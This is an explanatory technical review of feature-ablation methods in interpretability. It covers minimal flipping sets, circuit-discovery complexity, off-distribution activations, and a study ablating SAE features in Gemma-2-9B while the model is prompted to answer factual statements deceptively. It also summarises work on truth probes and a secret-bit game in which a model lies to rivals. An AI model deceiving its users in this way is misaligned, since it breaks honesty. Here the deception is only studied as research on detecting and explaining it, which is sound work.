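| Locally minimal | Putting back any single feature undoes it | {b, c, d} |
| Subset-minimal | Putting back any group of features undoes it | {b, c, d} |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller set anywhere flips the answer | {a, b} |

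The set {a, b, d} is quasi-minimal because putting a back undoes the flip, even though d is unnecessary. The set {a, b, c, d} is not even quasi-minimal, because the answer stays flipped whichever single feature is put back. The set {b, c, d} is subset-minimal but not cardinally minimal, because {a, b} is smaller. "Minimal ablation set" without qualification means a subset-minimal one.

A researcher who removes features in order and stops at the first flip gets a quasi-minimal set. The last feature removed is needed, because the answer had not flipped before its removal, but any of the others may be unnecessary. Oskin's median of 13 components is for sets of this kind.

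Local and subset minimality are equivalent when effects add, as they do in the example, but they can differ when features interact. Suppose an answer has a margin of 1.0 and removing feature f lowers it by 1.5. Two other features, g and h, are equally strong, and a later layer adds 1.0 to the margin whenever only one of them is present. Removing f alone leaves −0.5, which flips the answer. Removing f and either g or h leaves +0.5, and removing all three leaves −0.5. The set {f, g, h} is therefore locally minimal, because putting back any one feature undoes the flip, but it is not subset-minimal, because removing f alone also flips the answer.

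Hadad and colleagues make the same point with a small logical network. Niels and Iván also show, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, that a circuit can meet the widely used criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality and still contain a smaller circuit that meets all three.

### The number of tests, and when one pass is enough

Stronger guarantees need more tests. The table gives the number of tests for n candidate features, following Hadad and colleagues, and the values for n = 100. Each search starts with all the candidates removed, and removing them all must flip the answer.

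| Search | Guaranteed result | Tests | For n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection along a fixed order | quasi-minimal | about log₂ n | 7 |
| One pass, trying to put back each feature once | passes through a quasi-minimal set | n | 100 |
| Repeated passes until nothing more can go back | locally minimal | up to n(n + 1)/2 | 5,050 |
| Every set | cardinally minimal | 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰ |

One pass of n tests is enough to find a subset-minimal set if the test is monotonic, meaning that once a set flips the answer, every set that contains it does too. If putting a feature back undoes the flip at some point in the pass, it would still do so later, by monotonicity, because fewer features are removed by then. The feature therefore doesn't need to be tested again.

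Feature e breaks this guarantee. Removing all five features lowers the margin by 2.85. If we then try to restore them in the order a, b, d, c, e, restoring a, b or c undoes the flip, so only d and e go back. The pass ends with {a, b, c} still removed, which is more than necessary. Restoring b undid the flip earlier only because e was still removed, so a second pass can restore b and reach {a, c}.

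If effects add, leaving out features with negative scores makes the test monotonic, meaning that ablating more features never undoes a flip. If features interact, a larger set can undo a flip, as g and h show. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the flip rate fell after the 96th feature, so this must have happened for some inputs.

Hadad and colleagues prove monotonicity for a much stricter test. The circuit must match the model on every input in a continuous region, and for every combination of values that the other components can take over an equal or larger region. Only a formal verifier can establish this, and the networks they studied had between 8 and 72 components. For the largest, an image classifier, verifying only the condition on inputs took about 50 minutes per circuit on average, while a search that tested sample inputs took a quarter of a second. Their proof does not apply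 to an ordinary flip test on a language model, so repeated passes are safer.

### What must go and what must stay

Sets whose removal flips an answer are closely related to sets that are enough to keep it. Without e, the example is monotonic, and the answer survives if {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, d} or {b, c} is kept and the other two features are removed. Each of these four sets shares at least one feature with every flipping set. Otherwise, the removed features would include an entire flipping set, and the answer would flip.

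Hadad and colleagues prove this duality for monotonic tests. They call a set of components a blocking set if removing it leaves no working circuit, and show that under monotonicity the blocking sets are exactly the sets whose removal breaks the full model. The smallest working circuit is then the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set, and the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that shares a component with every working circuit.

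The duality can prove that a set is as small as possible without testing all the alternatives. In the example, {a, d} and {b, c} are each enough to keep the answer, and they share no features. Any flipping set must include a feature from each, so it needs at least two features, and {a, b} is cardinally minimal. Hadad and colleagues applied the idea in the other direction, to a digit classifier with 31 neurons. They collected blocking sets of up to three neurons and calculated the smallest set containing at least one neuron from each, which gives a lower limit on the size of any working circuit. In some runs, their one-pass search had already found a circuit of that size.

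Real models can violate the duality. *Learning What Matters* (2026) reports experiments in which a model had to follow a chain of three blocks of text to reach an answer. Hiding a single block flipped 64% to 95% of answers, which suggests that any sufficient set must contain all three. Yet the sufficient sets found by greedy search averaged only 1.4 to 1.6 blocks. The model often gave the right answer when shown only the last block, because that answer was the only value in view. The smallest set that preserves an answer may leave out most of what the model normally uses, and researchers cannot infer from a sufficient set alone which removals will flip the answer.

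### How hard is it to find the smallest set?

If the features' effects add, the smallest flipping set can be found easily by removing the features with the largest effects until the margin is negative. The problem is hard only when features interact, and in the worst case it is very hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of every layer of a transformer. Given a network, an input and a number u, the task is to find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output.

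They prove that the decision version is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. The problem is also W[1]-hard, even when the permitted set or the number of layers is small, so the time needed to find a set of u neurons probably has to grow like the network's size raised to a power that increases with u. No efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a set close to the smallest size, under any of the five definitions of approximation they considered.

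Finding a quasi-minimal circuit, by contrast, takes polynomial time. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this is why popular methods that delete one component at a time have a mixed record. These methods are good at finding circuits with at least one essential part, but those circuits often contain superfluous parts.

These are worst-case results, so trained networks may be easier than the ones in the proofs. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Researchers can also translate NP-complete problems into a standard logical form and use solvers that often work well on large cases.

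Their most useful positive result is that checking whether any set of up to k components from a pool can change the output is feasible as long as the pool is small, however large the network. A researcher can take the 20 features with the highest attribution scores and test every single feature, pair and triple in 1,350 runs. For a small model, testing all 1,048,575 possible sets is also feasible. An exhaustive search finds every minimal set in the pool, including alternatives such as {a, c} and {b, c, d} that a greedy search would miss. It can still overlook a smaller set that uses features outside the pool, and the more sets a researcher tries, the more likely it is that one flips the answer by chance.

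## What did ablation show about a model's true-or-false answers?

Tiwari and colleagues compared several ways of choosing features, instead of searching for the smallest set that flips each answer. They removed sets of 16 features on hundreds of factual statements and counted how many answers flipped. They mainly wanted to know whether the features that a truth probe reads also affect the model's answer. A probe's accuracy cannot show this, partly because a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with truth, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

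In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" with one word, "True" or "False". One version of the prompt told the model to be truthful, a second gave no such instruction, and a third told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 42-layer model from Google, only partly followed the deceptive instruction. On simple affirmative statements, its accuracy fell from 98% with the truthful prompt to 16% with the deceptive one, but on negated statements it fell only from 95% to 44%.

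Tiwari and colleagues used this model only with the deceptive prompt. Their 1,600 statements cover cities, Spanish–English translations, inventors, animal classes, chemical symbols and general facts, in affirmative and negated forms. They edited only layer 20. Long and colleagues had found probes most accurate near layer 21, but *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) includes SAEs for the instruction-tuned model only at layers 9, 20 and 31. The layer-20 SAE they used has 16,384 features.

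### The probe and the two rankings

The probe follows a method from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*. It addresses a known weakness of truth probes, which often fail on negated statements when researchers train them only on affirmative ones. The method approximates each activation as

x ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction t_P captures differences between true and false statements that reverse under negation, while t_G captures those that stay the same. Tiwari and colleagues kept only t_G and scored each statement by its activation's component along it. Given one true and one false statement, this score is higher for the true one 98% of the time, even though the prompt asks for wrong answers.

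The researchers also considered a logistic regression probe. It was accurate too, but its most important features depended on the strength of the penalty used in training, which is an arbitrary setting. When they compared the top 30 features of the unpenalised probe with the top 30 under the strongest penalty they tried, only 7% of the features on either list were on both.

They then ranked the SAE's features in two ways:

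- Probe alignment is |t_G · dᵢ|, the size of the overlap between a feature's direction and the probe's.
- Gradient sensitivity is the average of |∂M/∂fᵢ| over the statements, where M = logit(True) − logit(False).

Neither ranking takes into account how strongly a feature is active, so gradient sensitivity is not an attribution score.

The two rankings had little in common. They shared 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200. Unrelated rankings would share about 0.6 and 2.4 on average, so even this small overlap is far above chance. Over the whole dictionary, the rank correlation was 0.10.

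### Flip rates for sets of 16

The table shows averages over five samples of 600 statements. "Shared" features rank high on both lists. The "activation-aware mask" is Tiwari and colleagues' learned mask, which uses the features' strengths as well as their directions. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's score.

| Features removed | Flip rate | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
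| Activation-aware mask | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Shared | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradient sensitivity | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The flip rates had standard deviations of at most 1 percentage point across the five samples. This spread understates the uncertainty about new statements, because five samples of 600 statements drawn from a pool of 1,600 must overlap.

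Ablating the shared features flipped twice as many answers as ablating the features most aligned with the probe, but moved the probe's score less than a third as far. A feature can therefore strongly affect the probe's score without much effect on the answer. The comparison with the random set is less informative, since most features are inactive on any given statement.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B with a different method. The prompt contained a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model was supposed to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals read the bit better than one trained only on conversations with allies. But when the bit was 1, adding varying amounts of the first probe's direction to layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 37% and 52%,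 while adding the ally-only probe's direction moved it between 16% and 93%.

Tiwari and colleagues say that larger shifts in the probe's score go with lower flip rates. This is true of the shared and probe-aligned sets, but the mask produced both the largest shift and the highest flip rate. Only 3 of the mask's 16 features are among the 16 most aligned with the probe. The probe did help to find influential features when the selection also considered how active they were, so Tiwari and colleagues criticize only rankings based on direction alone.

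Their explanation for the shared set's success is less convincing. They argue that the overlap of the two rankings keeps features that are both active and aligned, but neither formula includes activity, and they measured a correlation of only 0.07 between the gradient ranking and average feature strength. The low flip rate of the top gradient features is also weak evidence about attribution scores, since a ranking that included strength and sign could have chosen very different features.

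Choosing features on the same statements used to test them can inflate flip rates. To check for this, Tiwari and colleagues derived the probe and both rankings from half of the statements and ran the ablations on the other half. The 28 shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for 28 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1.0% for random ones. The order was the same as in the main comparison, but the shared set led by only 3.7 points. With 800 statements, the 95% interval for that lead is roughly 1 to 7 points, treating the two rates as independent. This test didn't include the mask, which had the highest flip rate in the main comparison.

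### Removing the whole probe direction

In a separate comparison, Tiwari and colleagues projected t_G out of the activation. This flipped 18.1% of answers, while ablating the shared set of 16 features again flipped 12.1%. They conclude that these features recover two-thirds of the direction's effect, and that the effect is therefore concentrated in them.

The changes in the probe's score make this doubtful. Projection removes the activation's entire component along t_G, but removing the shared features changed that component by only about 5%. If losing the component caused the flips, removing the shared features should have caused far fewer. The shared features probably affect the answer mostly through other directions, which the probe doesn't measure. Similar flip rates also don't show that the two ablations flipped the answers to the same statements.

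### More features, fewer flips

Removing more shared features initially flipped more answers. In one run, removing 16 features flipped 13.0% of answers and removing 54 flipped 26.9%. Tiwari and colleagues also cumulatively removed the 126 features that appear in the top 1,024 of both rankings, starting with the most important. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 features removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed.

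The average margin in favour of "True" fell from 2.28 to 0.10 with 96 features removed and recovered to 1.87 with 126 removed, which fits their explanation that removing the last features pushes the answer back. Their appendix calls this the probe margin but treats it as the model's confidence in its answers. The margin's average size, ignoring sign, stayed between 1.7 and 2.8 throughout, so the model had not simply become indifferent between the two answers.

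Opposing effects are unsurprising, because both rankings use absolute values. Long lists also overlap more by chance. Two unrelated rankings would share 1,024²/16,384 = 64 of their top 1,024 features by chance, which is half the number Tiwari and colleagues found. For the top 100, the observed overlap was about 20 times the chance level.

Interactions between features could also produce this curve, though. Removing only the last 30 features would test this directly. If the features' effects add, the average margin should rise by about 1.8.

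### Could the flips be damage?

Tiwari and colleagues give several reasons to think the ablations did not simply break the model. The model still answered with a valid "True" or "False" every time, so it was not producing gibberish, though the ablations could still have corrupted its judgement. Removing the shared set changed the model's next-token distribution by an average KL divergence of 0.11 nats, compared with 0.05 for the probe-aligned set.

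A KL divergence of 0.11 is evidence against a wholesale disruption of the output. It is also about as much as it takes to flip a close answer. In the earlier two-answer example, lowering the margin from 0.4 to −0.6 flipped the answer with a divergence of 0.12. KL divergence cannot distinguish the removal of a normal cause from mild damage that happens to push the answer in the same direction.

Comparing the sizes of the edits gives better evidence. The shared features made up 5.7% of the activation's length and the probe-aligned features 13.9%, yet removing the shared features flipped twice as many answers. If the damage depended only on the size of the edit, removing the probe-aligned features would have flipped more. But later layers may be more sensitive to some directions than others, and the shared features had to rank high on that sensitivity. An equally large edit along other sensitive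 directions might also flip many answers, whether or not the model normally uses those directions.

### Which way did the answers move?

On 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Most of this imbalance comes from the answers the model gave before the removal, but Tiwari and colleagues regard the consistent direction of the changes as a sign that the features cause the answer.

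| Answer before ablation | Statements | Flipped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 710 | 86 | 12.1% |
| False | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |

The raw counts differ by a factor of more than 21, but the rates differ by a factor of less than 3. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if the two rates were equal. This is moderate evidence that the ablation pushed the model towards "False", and the margins provide more. At 96 features, the average margin in favour of "True" had fallen to 0.10, but the average size of the margin, regardless of which answer it favoured, remained large. If the ablation had only made the model less confident, both averages would have shrunk.

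The direction of the flips also varies by topic. In a sample of 70 statements from each of the 12 categories, 8.1% of answers flipped, 61 to "False" and 7 to "True". Negated translations accounted for five of the seven flips to "True" but only four of the flips to "False".

Removing the features made the model answer wrongly more often, as it had been instructed to, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Since there are only two possible answers, every flip makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The number of correct answers fell from 322 to 264, so 74 of the 90 flips made a right answer wrong and 16 did the reverse.

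Therefore, at least 70 of the 86 flips to "False" were on true statements. If half of the 800 statements were true, the model had originally answered "True" to 316 true statements and 394 false ones. The ablation then flipped at least 22% of those true statements and at most about 4% of those false ones. The difference would still be large if 40% or 60% of the statements were true.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the shared features control a fixed bias in the output, not its factual correctness. A fixed bias could produce such uneven flips if the model's margins were smaller on true statements, where the instruction pushes it towards answering "False". Alternatively, the features may be more active on true statements and carry some information about truth. Comparing the average change in margin on true statements with that on false ones would help to decide between these explanations.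 Jayabahu recommends splitting results by the correct answer because two of the models in the secret-bit game answered rivals falsely about half the time simply by always giving the same answer.

Subtracting a feature is also a limited test of truth because it pushes the activation only one way along the feature's direction, since feature strengths are never negative. Jayabahu pushed Gemma-2-9B along a probe's direction in a version of the game where the model had to infer the bit. Pushing one way produced more truthful answers when the bit was 1 and fewer when it was 0, and pushing the other way did the reverse. Either a bias towards one answer or a feature that the model uses to represent the bit would have this effect. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that edits meant to repair a model's reasoning often just favour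 one label everywhere.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used a more demanding test, moving the activations of false statements towards "true" and those of true statements towards "false". It measured how much of the normal gap between the model's answers to true and false statements each edit closed. For one probe on LLaMA-2-13B, the first edit closed 85% of the gap and the second closed 97%. Subtracting features from both kinds of statement doesn't test whether answers can be moved in both directions.

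### How far does the result extend?

For this model, layer and prompt, the experiment gives good evidence that some small sets of features affect the answer more than others, and that alignment with an accurate probe is a poor way to find them. It does not identify a mechanism of deception, and Tiwari and colleagues say that their results do not establish a general one. The model received the deceptive instruction in every run, so the features may support "True" in any factual judgement, including an honest one. Removing the same features under the truthful prompt would test this.

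Other layers may well give different results. Jayabahu's two probe directions had strong effects on Gemma-2-9B's answers at layer 24 but almost none at layer 40. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple facts at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes from layers 4 to 10 were nearly perfect on similar statements but systematically wrong on negated ones. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem.

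Models also differ in how well they follow an instruction to answer wrongly. Long and colleagues found that Mistral-7B still judged 92% of affirmative statements correctly when given that instruction, so the same ablation would mostly test its honest answers.

Tiwari and colleagues also examined a second model, Qwen3-8B, using a probe that distinguishes correct code from code that merely passes the visible tests. The SAE's decoded sum preserved only 26% of the probe's margin, and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Removing 50 features flipped 32.7% of the probe's decisions when it was applied to the decoded sum, but only 2.1% when it was applied to the original activation. They judged that a precondition for their method had not been met and drew no conclusions about the model's behaviour.

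## Can a flip come from an internal state the model never reaches by itself?

An ablation changes the activation partway through the network, so the later layers may receive an off-distribution activation, a vector that no ordinary input produces. Training adjusts the later layers only to activations that arise from real text, and their response to anything else is a by-product. The model in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment always gave a valid answer, but a valid answer can still come from an abnormal internal state. A flip caused by such a state would reveal little about how the model normally reaches its answer.

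### Is zero an ordinary value?

The main defence of zero ablation is that most SAE features are zero on most tokens, so zeroing one sets it to a value it often has anyway. Neurons and attention heads usually have no such default value. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) notes that researchers generally don't consider zero ablation principled, but makes an exception for units that default to zero, such as SAE features.

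A small experiment by an independent researcher illustrates the problem in attention heads. The researcher took an SAE feature of Gemma-2-2B that is active when a word or phrase appears for the second time, and tested which heads in the same layer drive it. Setting one head's output to zero cut the feature's strength by 57%, but replacing the output with its average (mean ablation) raised the strength by 7%. Heads rarely if ever output exactly zero, so zeroing may have disturbed the layer. But both results could be right if the head adds roughly the same amount to the feature on every prompt, because zeroing removes that amount and mean ablation keeps it. The experiment covered only one model and one layer.

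Some SAE features are usually nonzero. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines features that are active on a large share of tokens. The study removed the directions of these features from the activations of Gemma-2-2B and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer such features. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparser features did not have this effect. The frequently active features therefore reflect something in the model's activations, and zeroing one of them gives it an unusual value.

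Ablating a feature may leave a combination of feature values that the model never produces by itself, even if each feature is often zero. Suppose one feature is active on every noun and another on every plural noun. Both are zero on most tokens, but the second is never active without the first. If the first is ablated on a plural noun, the later layers receive the plural-noun feature without the noun feature.

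Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove a related result for coordinate patching, which replaces some entries of one activation with the same entries from another. Suppose ordinary activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Combining the first entry of (r, 0) with the second entry of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Patching always stays inside the ordinary region only if that region contains every combination of the values its entries take separately. A convex region meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

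The same reasoning applies if we treat feature strengths as the entries. Zeroing a feature amounts to copying its value from an input where the feature is inactive. The model can reach the resulting activation by itself only if some input produces that zero together with all the other strengths and the same reconstruction error.

Requiring an edited activation to match one the model has produced by itself would be too strict. Almost every new sentence produces a combination of feature strengths that the model has never had before, and models usually still work. An edit should be judged by whether the later layers respond to the edited activation as they do to other new ones.

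Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested how much the combination of latents matters. They moved real activations in an early layer step by step towards various targets, and recorded the step at which the final layer's activations changed fastest. An earlier step means the model is more sensitive to the direction of the target.

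| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Features matched for frequency, strength and angle to the strongest feature | 43.5 |
| Features matched for frequency and strength only | 49.6 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance as real activations | 52.5 |

Matching the ordinary frequencies and strengths of features was therefore not enough to imitate a real activation, because the relations between features mattered too. Giglemiani and colleagues also found that small changes to a real activation have little effect on the final layer, and that even their best artificial activations were more sensitive to such changes. But they replaced all the active features at once. Removing one feature leaves most of the structure in place, and if the edit is small, it may have little effect on the final layer.

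Lindsey found that ablating a feature affects a model's performance much more than doubling its strength. The two edits move the activation equally far, so distance alone cannot explain the difference. One explanation is that the model's performance depends on what the feature normally contributes, which would support using ablation as a test.

### When does an unnatural activation matter?

Grant and colleagues measured how far three kinds of intervention move activations away from ordinary ones. For SAEs, they compared 2,000 activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the SAE's reconstructions of them, and found a larger difference than between sets of ordinary activations. They did not ablate any features, so the difference comes from dropping the reconstruction error and doesn't show how far subtracting a feature moves the activation.

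They argue that such a departure is often harmless. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v to the activation does not change the result. They call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or has side effects that appear only in some contexts. Activating a hidden pathway doesn't prevent a researcher from showing that an edit can control the answer, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally produces that answer.

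Their example is a small network with four inputs and three units:

- Unit 1 computes max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5).
- Unit 2 computes max(0, x₂ − 0.5).
- Unit 3 computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄).

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two ordinary activations. The intervention adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to class B's activations.

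| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both B activations flip to A, so the flip rate is 100%. But the first flips only because of unit 3, which is inactive on all four ordinary activations. The second flips because of unit 1, which also produces the score of an ordinary A activation.

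Grant and colleagues point out that the flip disappears if the researcher moves the edited activation to the nearest weighted average of the two A activations. They take this as confirmation that the flip came from the departure. However, the nearest average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both edited activations, and its score is 0. The correction therefore also removes the flip that used an ordinary unit. It does this by moving the activation to a point that the network does not assign to class A, and an average of ordinary activations is not necessarily ordinary itself.

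An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the first edited activation gives class A in most contexts, but the output switches to a third class once a context value passes 0.75. Without the edit, that value would have to exceed 1. Testing only low context values would miss the problem, so Grant and colleagues recommend repeating interventions in varied contexts.

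### A flip through a silent unit

Removing a single feature can also activate a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose features a and b always have equal strength, a later unit computes u = max(0, b − a), and the answer's margin is 1 − 3u. The table shows an input where both strengths are 1.

| Features removed | u | Margin | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | no |
| a | 1 | −2 | yes |
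| b | 0 | 1 | no |
| a and b | 0 | 1 | no |

Zero is an ordinary value for a, because a and b are both zero on many inputs. But a is never zero while b is 1. The flip depends entirely on u, which is inactive on every ordinary input.

A flip can come from a state the model never reaches by itself even when the ablation set is small and the flips are consistent. Here, {a} is a minimal ablation set with one member, and ablating it flips the answer on every input where both features' strengths exceed ⅓. Patching in a value from another real input can cause the same problem. If both features have strength 0.5 on that other input, copying its value of a gives u = 0.5 and a margin of −0.5, which also flips the answer.

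One can reasonably argue that a was still a cause of the original answer, because b would have activated u if a had not cancelled it. Mueller quotes the philosopher David Lewis's definition, by which an event depends on a cause if it would not have occurred without that cause. Whether a meets this definition depends on what "without a" means. If a is ablated and b stays as it was, the answer changes. On an input that did not activate a, b would have been absent too, and the answer would have been the same.

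Mueller uses a similar story, which he credits to Ned Hall, for a different purpose. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. In the network, the boulder corresponds to whatever activates both features, and ducking corresponds to feature a. Most people would say that ducking saved the hiker, which suggests that feature a should count as a cause.

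The comparison is imperfect because boulders do sometimes hit people who fail to duck, whereas u is never active on an ordinary input. Deleting u would leave every ordinary answer and margin unchanged, and a and b would then have no effect. Therefore, a is not part of the explanation of how the model normally reaches its answer.

This conclusion would change if b sometimes exceeded a. Suppose that on one input in a hundred, a is weak enough for u to become active and change the answer. Then u is part of the model's ordinary behaviour, and a is useful because it keeps u inactive on the other 99. Whether a pathway is hidden therefore depends on which inputs count as ordinary, and researchers can only check a sample of them.

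### Features that cancel in real SAEs

Grant and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a layer adds one entry of the activation and subtracts another that always equals it. They think such exact cancellation is unlikely in trained models because it would require closely matching weights. But an SAE can divide an activation into features that cancel each other even if the model itself has no such arrangement.

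*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* presents evidence that this happens. In the middle layers of the ten models it covers, a few extremely large values cause 70% to 99.9% of the variance in activations to lie along one direction. An SAE can reproduce this component with a single feature along that direction, or with several features that point only partly along it and whose sideways parts cancel. Ablating one of those several features leaves the sideways parts of the others uncancelled.

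To test this, the study ranked features by how much ablating them increased the model's prediction loss. It then removed only the sideways parts of the top 50, leaving the main direction intact. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, this caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole features. The damage therefore did not come from losing the main direction, and broken cancellation is a plausible explanation.

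The features that share the main direction make up about 1% of the active dictionary, but they cause 2 to 66 times their share of the total ablation damage. They also depend on the SAE's random starting point. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no close counterpart in a second SAE. A researcher who selects features by the size of their effect may therefore be selecting artifacts of SAE training.

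These experiments measured prediction loss, not flips. The problem was mildest in the Gemma models. In Gemma-2-9B, 92% of the top 50 features had a counterpart in a second SAE. Tiwari and colleagues used a layer near the middle of an instruction-tuned version of that model, so broken cancellation is less likely to explain their flips, although they used a different SAE.

Whether an SAE learns cancelling features also depends on how it is trained. Keeping only the k largest strengths does not discourage them, but adding a penalty on the sum of the strengths does, because a feature that points partly sideways needs more strength to contribute the same amount along the main direction. In GPT-2, this penalty raised the share of top-50 features with a counterpart from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy in the SAE.

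### The subspace-patching illusion

A single direction can also combine a component that varies with the input but doesn't affect the output with one that is constant but would affect the output if it changed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates this with subspace patching, which copies only the component along one direction from another input's activation. Its example network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so only h₃ carries the number to the output.

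Now we patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Copying h₃ would give the same output, but this patch leaves h₃ unchanged. It activates h₂ instead, because h₁ differs between the two inputs.

Ablating an SAE feature with this direction would cause a similar problem. If the feature contributes (0.5, 0.5, 0) to the activation (1, 0, 1), subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0. Because h₂ is always zero in ordinary runs, other features or the error would have to cancel this feature's contribution to h₂. SAEs are trained to reproduce activations, not to change outputs, so SAE training should be less likely to produce such a direction than a search for effective patches.

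*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences that mention two people, one of them twice, with the name that appears only once. For example, if a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave something to someone, the right completion is "Mary". The researchers trained one direction inside an MLP layer (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) so that patching along it would make the model choose the wrong name. They also trained one in the residual stream. In a further test, they removed the part of each direction that they classed as having no effect on the output.

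| What the patch replaces | Fall in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP layer's whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the layer's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer, but replacing only one direction in it weakened that answer by almost half. Removing the ineffective part of that direction eliminated most of this effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same removal, and according to the study, patches there are less prone to the illusion. This is mildly reassuring for SAE ablations in the residual stream.

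*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to the word "illusion". They argue that a direction the model really uses will often overlap with parts of the activation that the next layer ignores, because nothing in training prevents it. To show that the test is too strict, they apply it to h₃, which the original study treats as the correct direction. When they remove the part of h₃ that the next layer ignores, patching 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains.

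That figure depends on the length of the remaining direction. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length. When the supposedly illusory direction is treated the same way, it keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ keeps. If we rescale both to unit length, as patching along a direction normally requires, both keep their full effect. Either way, the test fails to identify the illusory direction in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' criticism of the test.

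They also interpret the 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* argues that a shift of almost half the logit difference matters even if it flips few answers, because three components with that effect would together flip them reliably.

Neither patch in the small network produces an ordinary activation. Copying h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), even though h₁ and h₃ are always equal in ordinary runs. This mismatch is harmless because the output ignores h₁. Patching along the illusory direction, however, works only by activating h₂, which is always zero in ordinary runs. This difference remains whether or not "illusion" is the right word. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* concedes that choosing different axes for the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions, but argues that in a real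 transformer, such a change would have to mix separate components of the model.

### How often do interventions use hidden pathways?

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They set each planted unit's threshold just above the highest input it receives on any test prompt, so the unit stays inactive and the model's answers don't change. They then used several patching methods to change answers, for instance from "he" to "she", and switched the planted units off again to see which changes depended on them.

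Methods that search for an effective direction often found these pathways. In most versions of the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of one such method's successes came mainly from planted units. On a subject-verb agreement task, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Searching for feature sets that flip an answer carries a similar risk, because it also selects for effect on the output, regardless of which pathway produces it.

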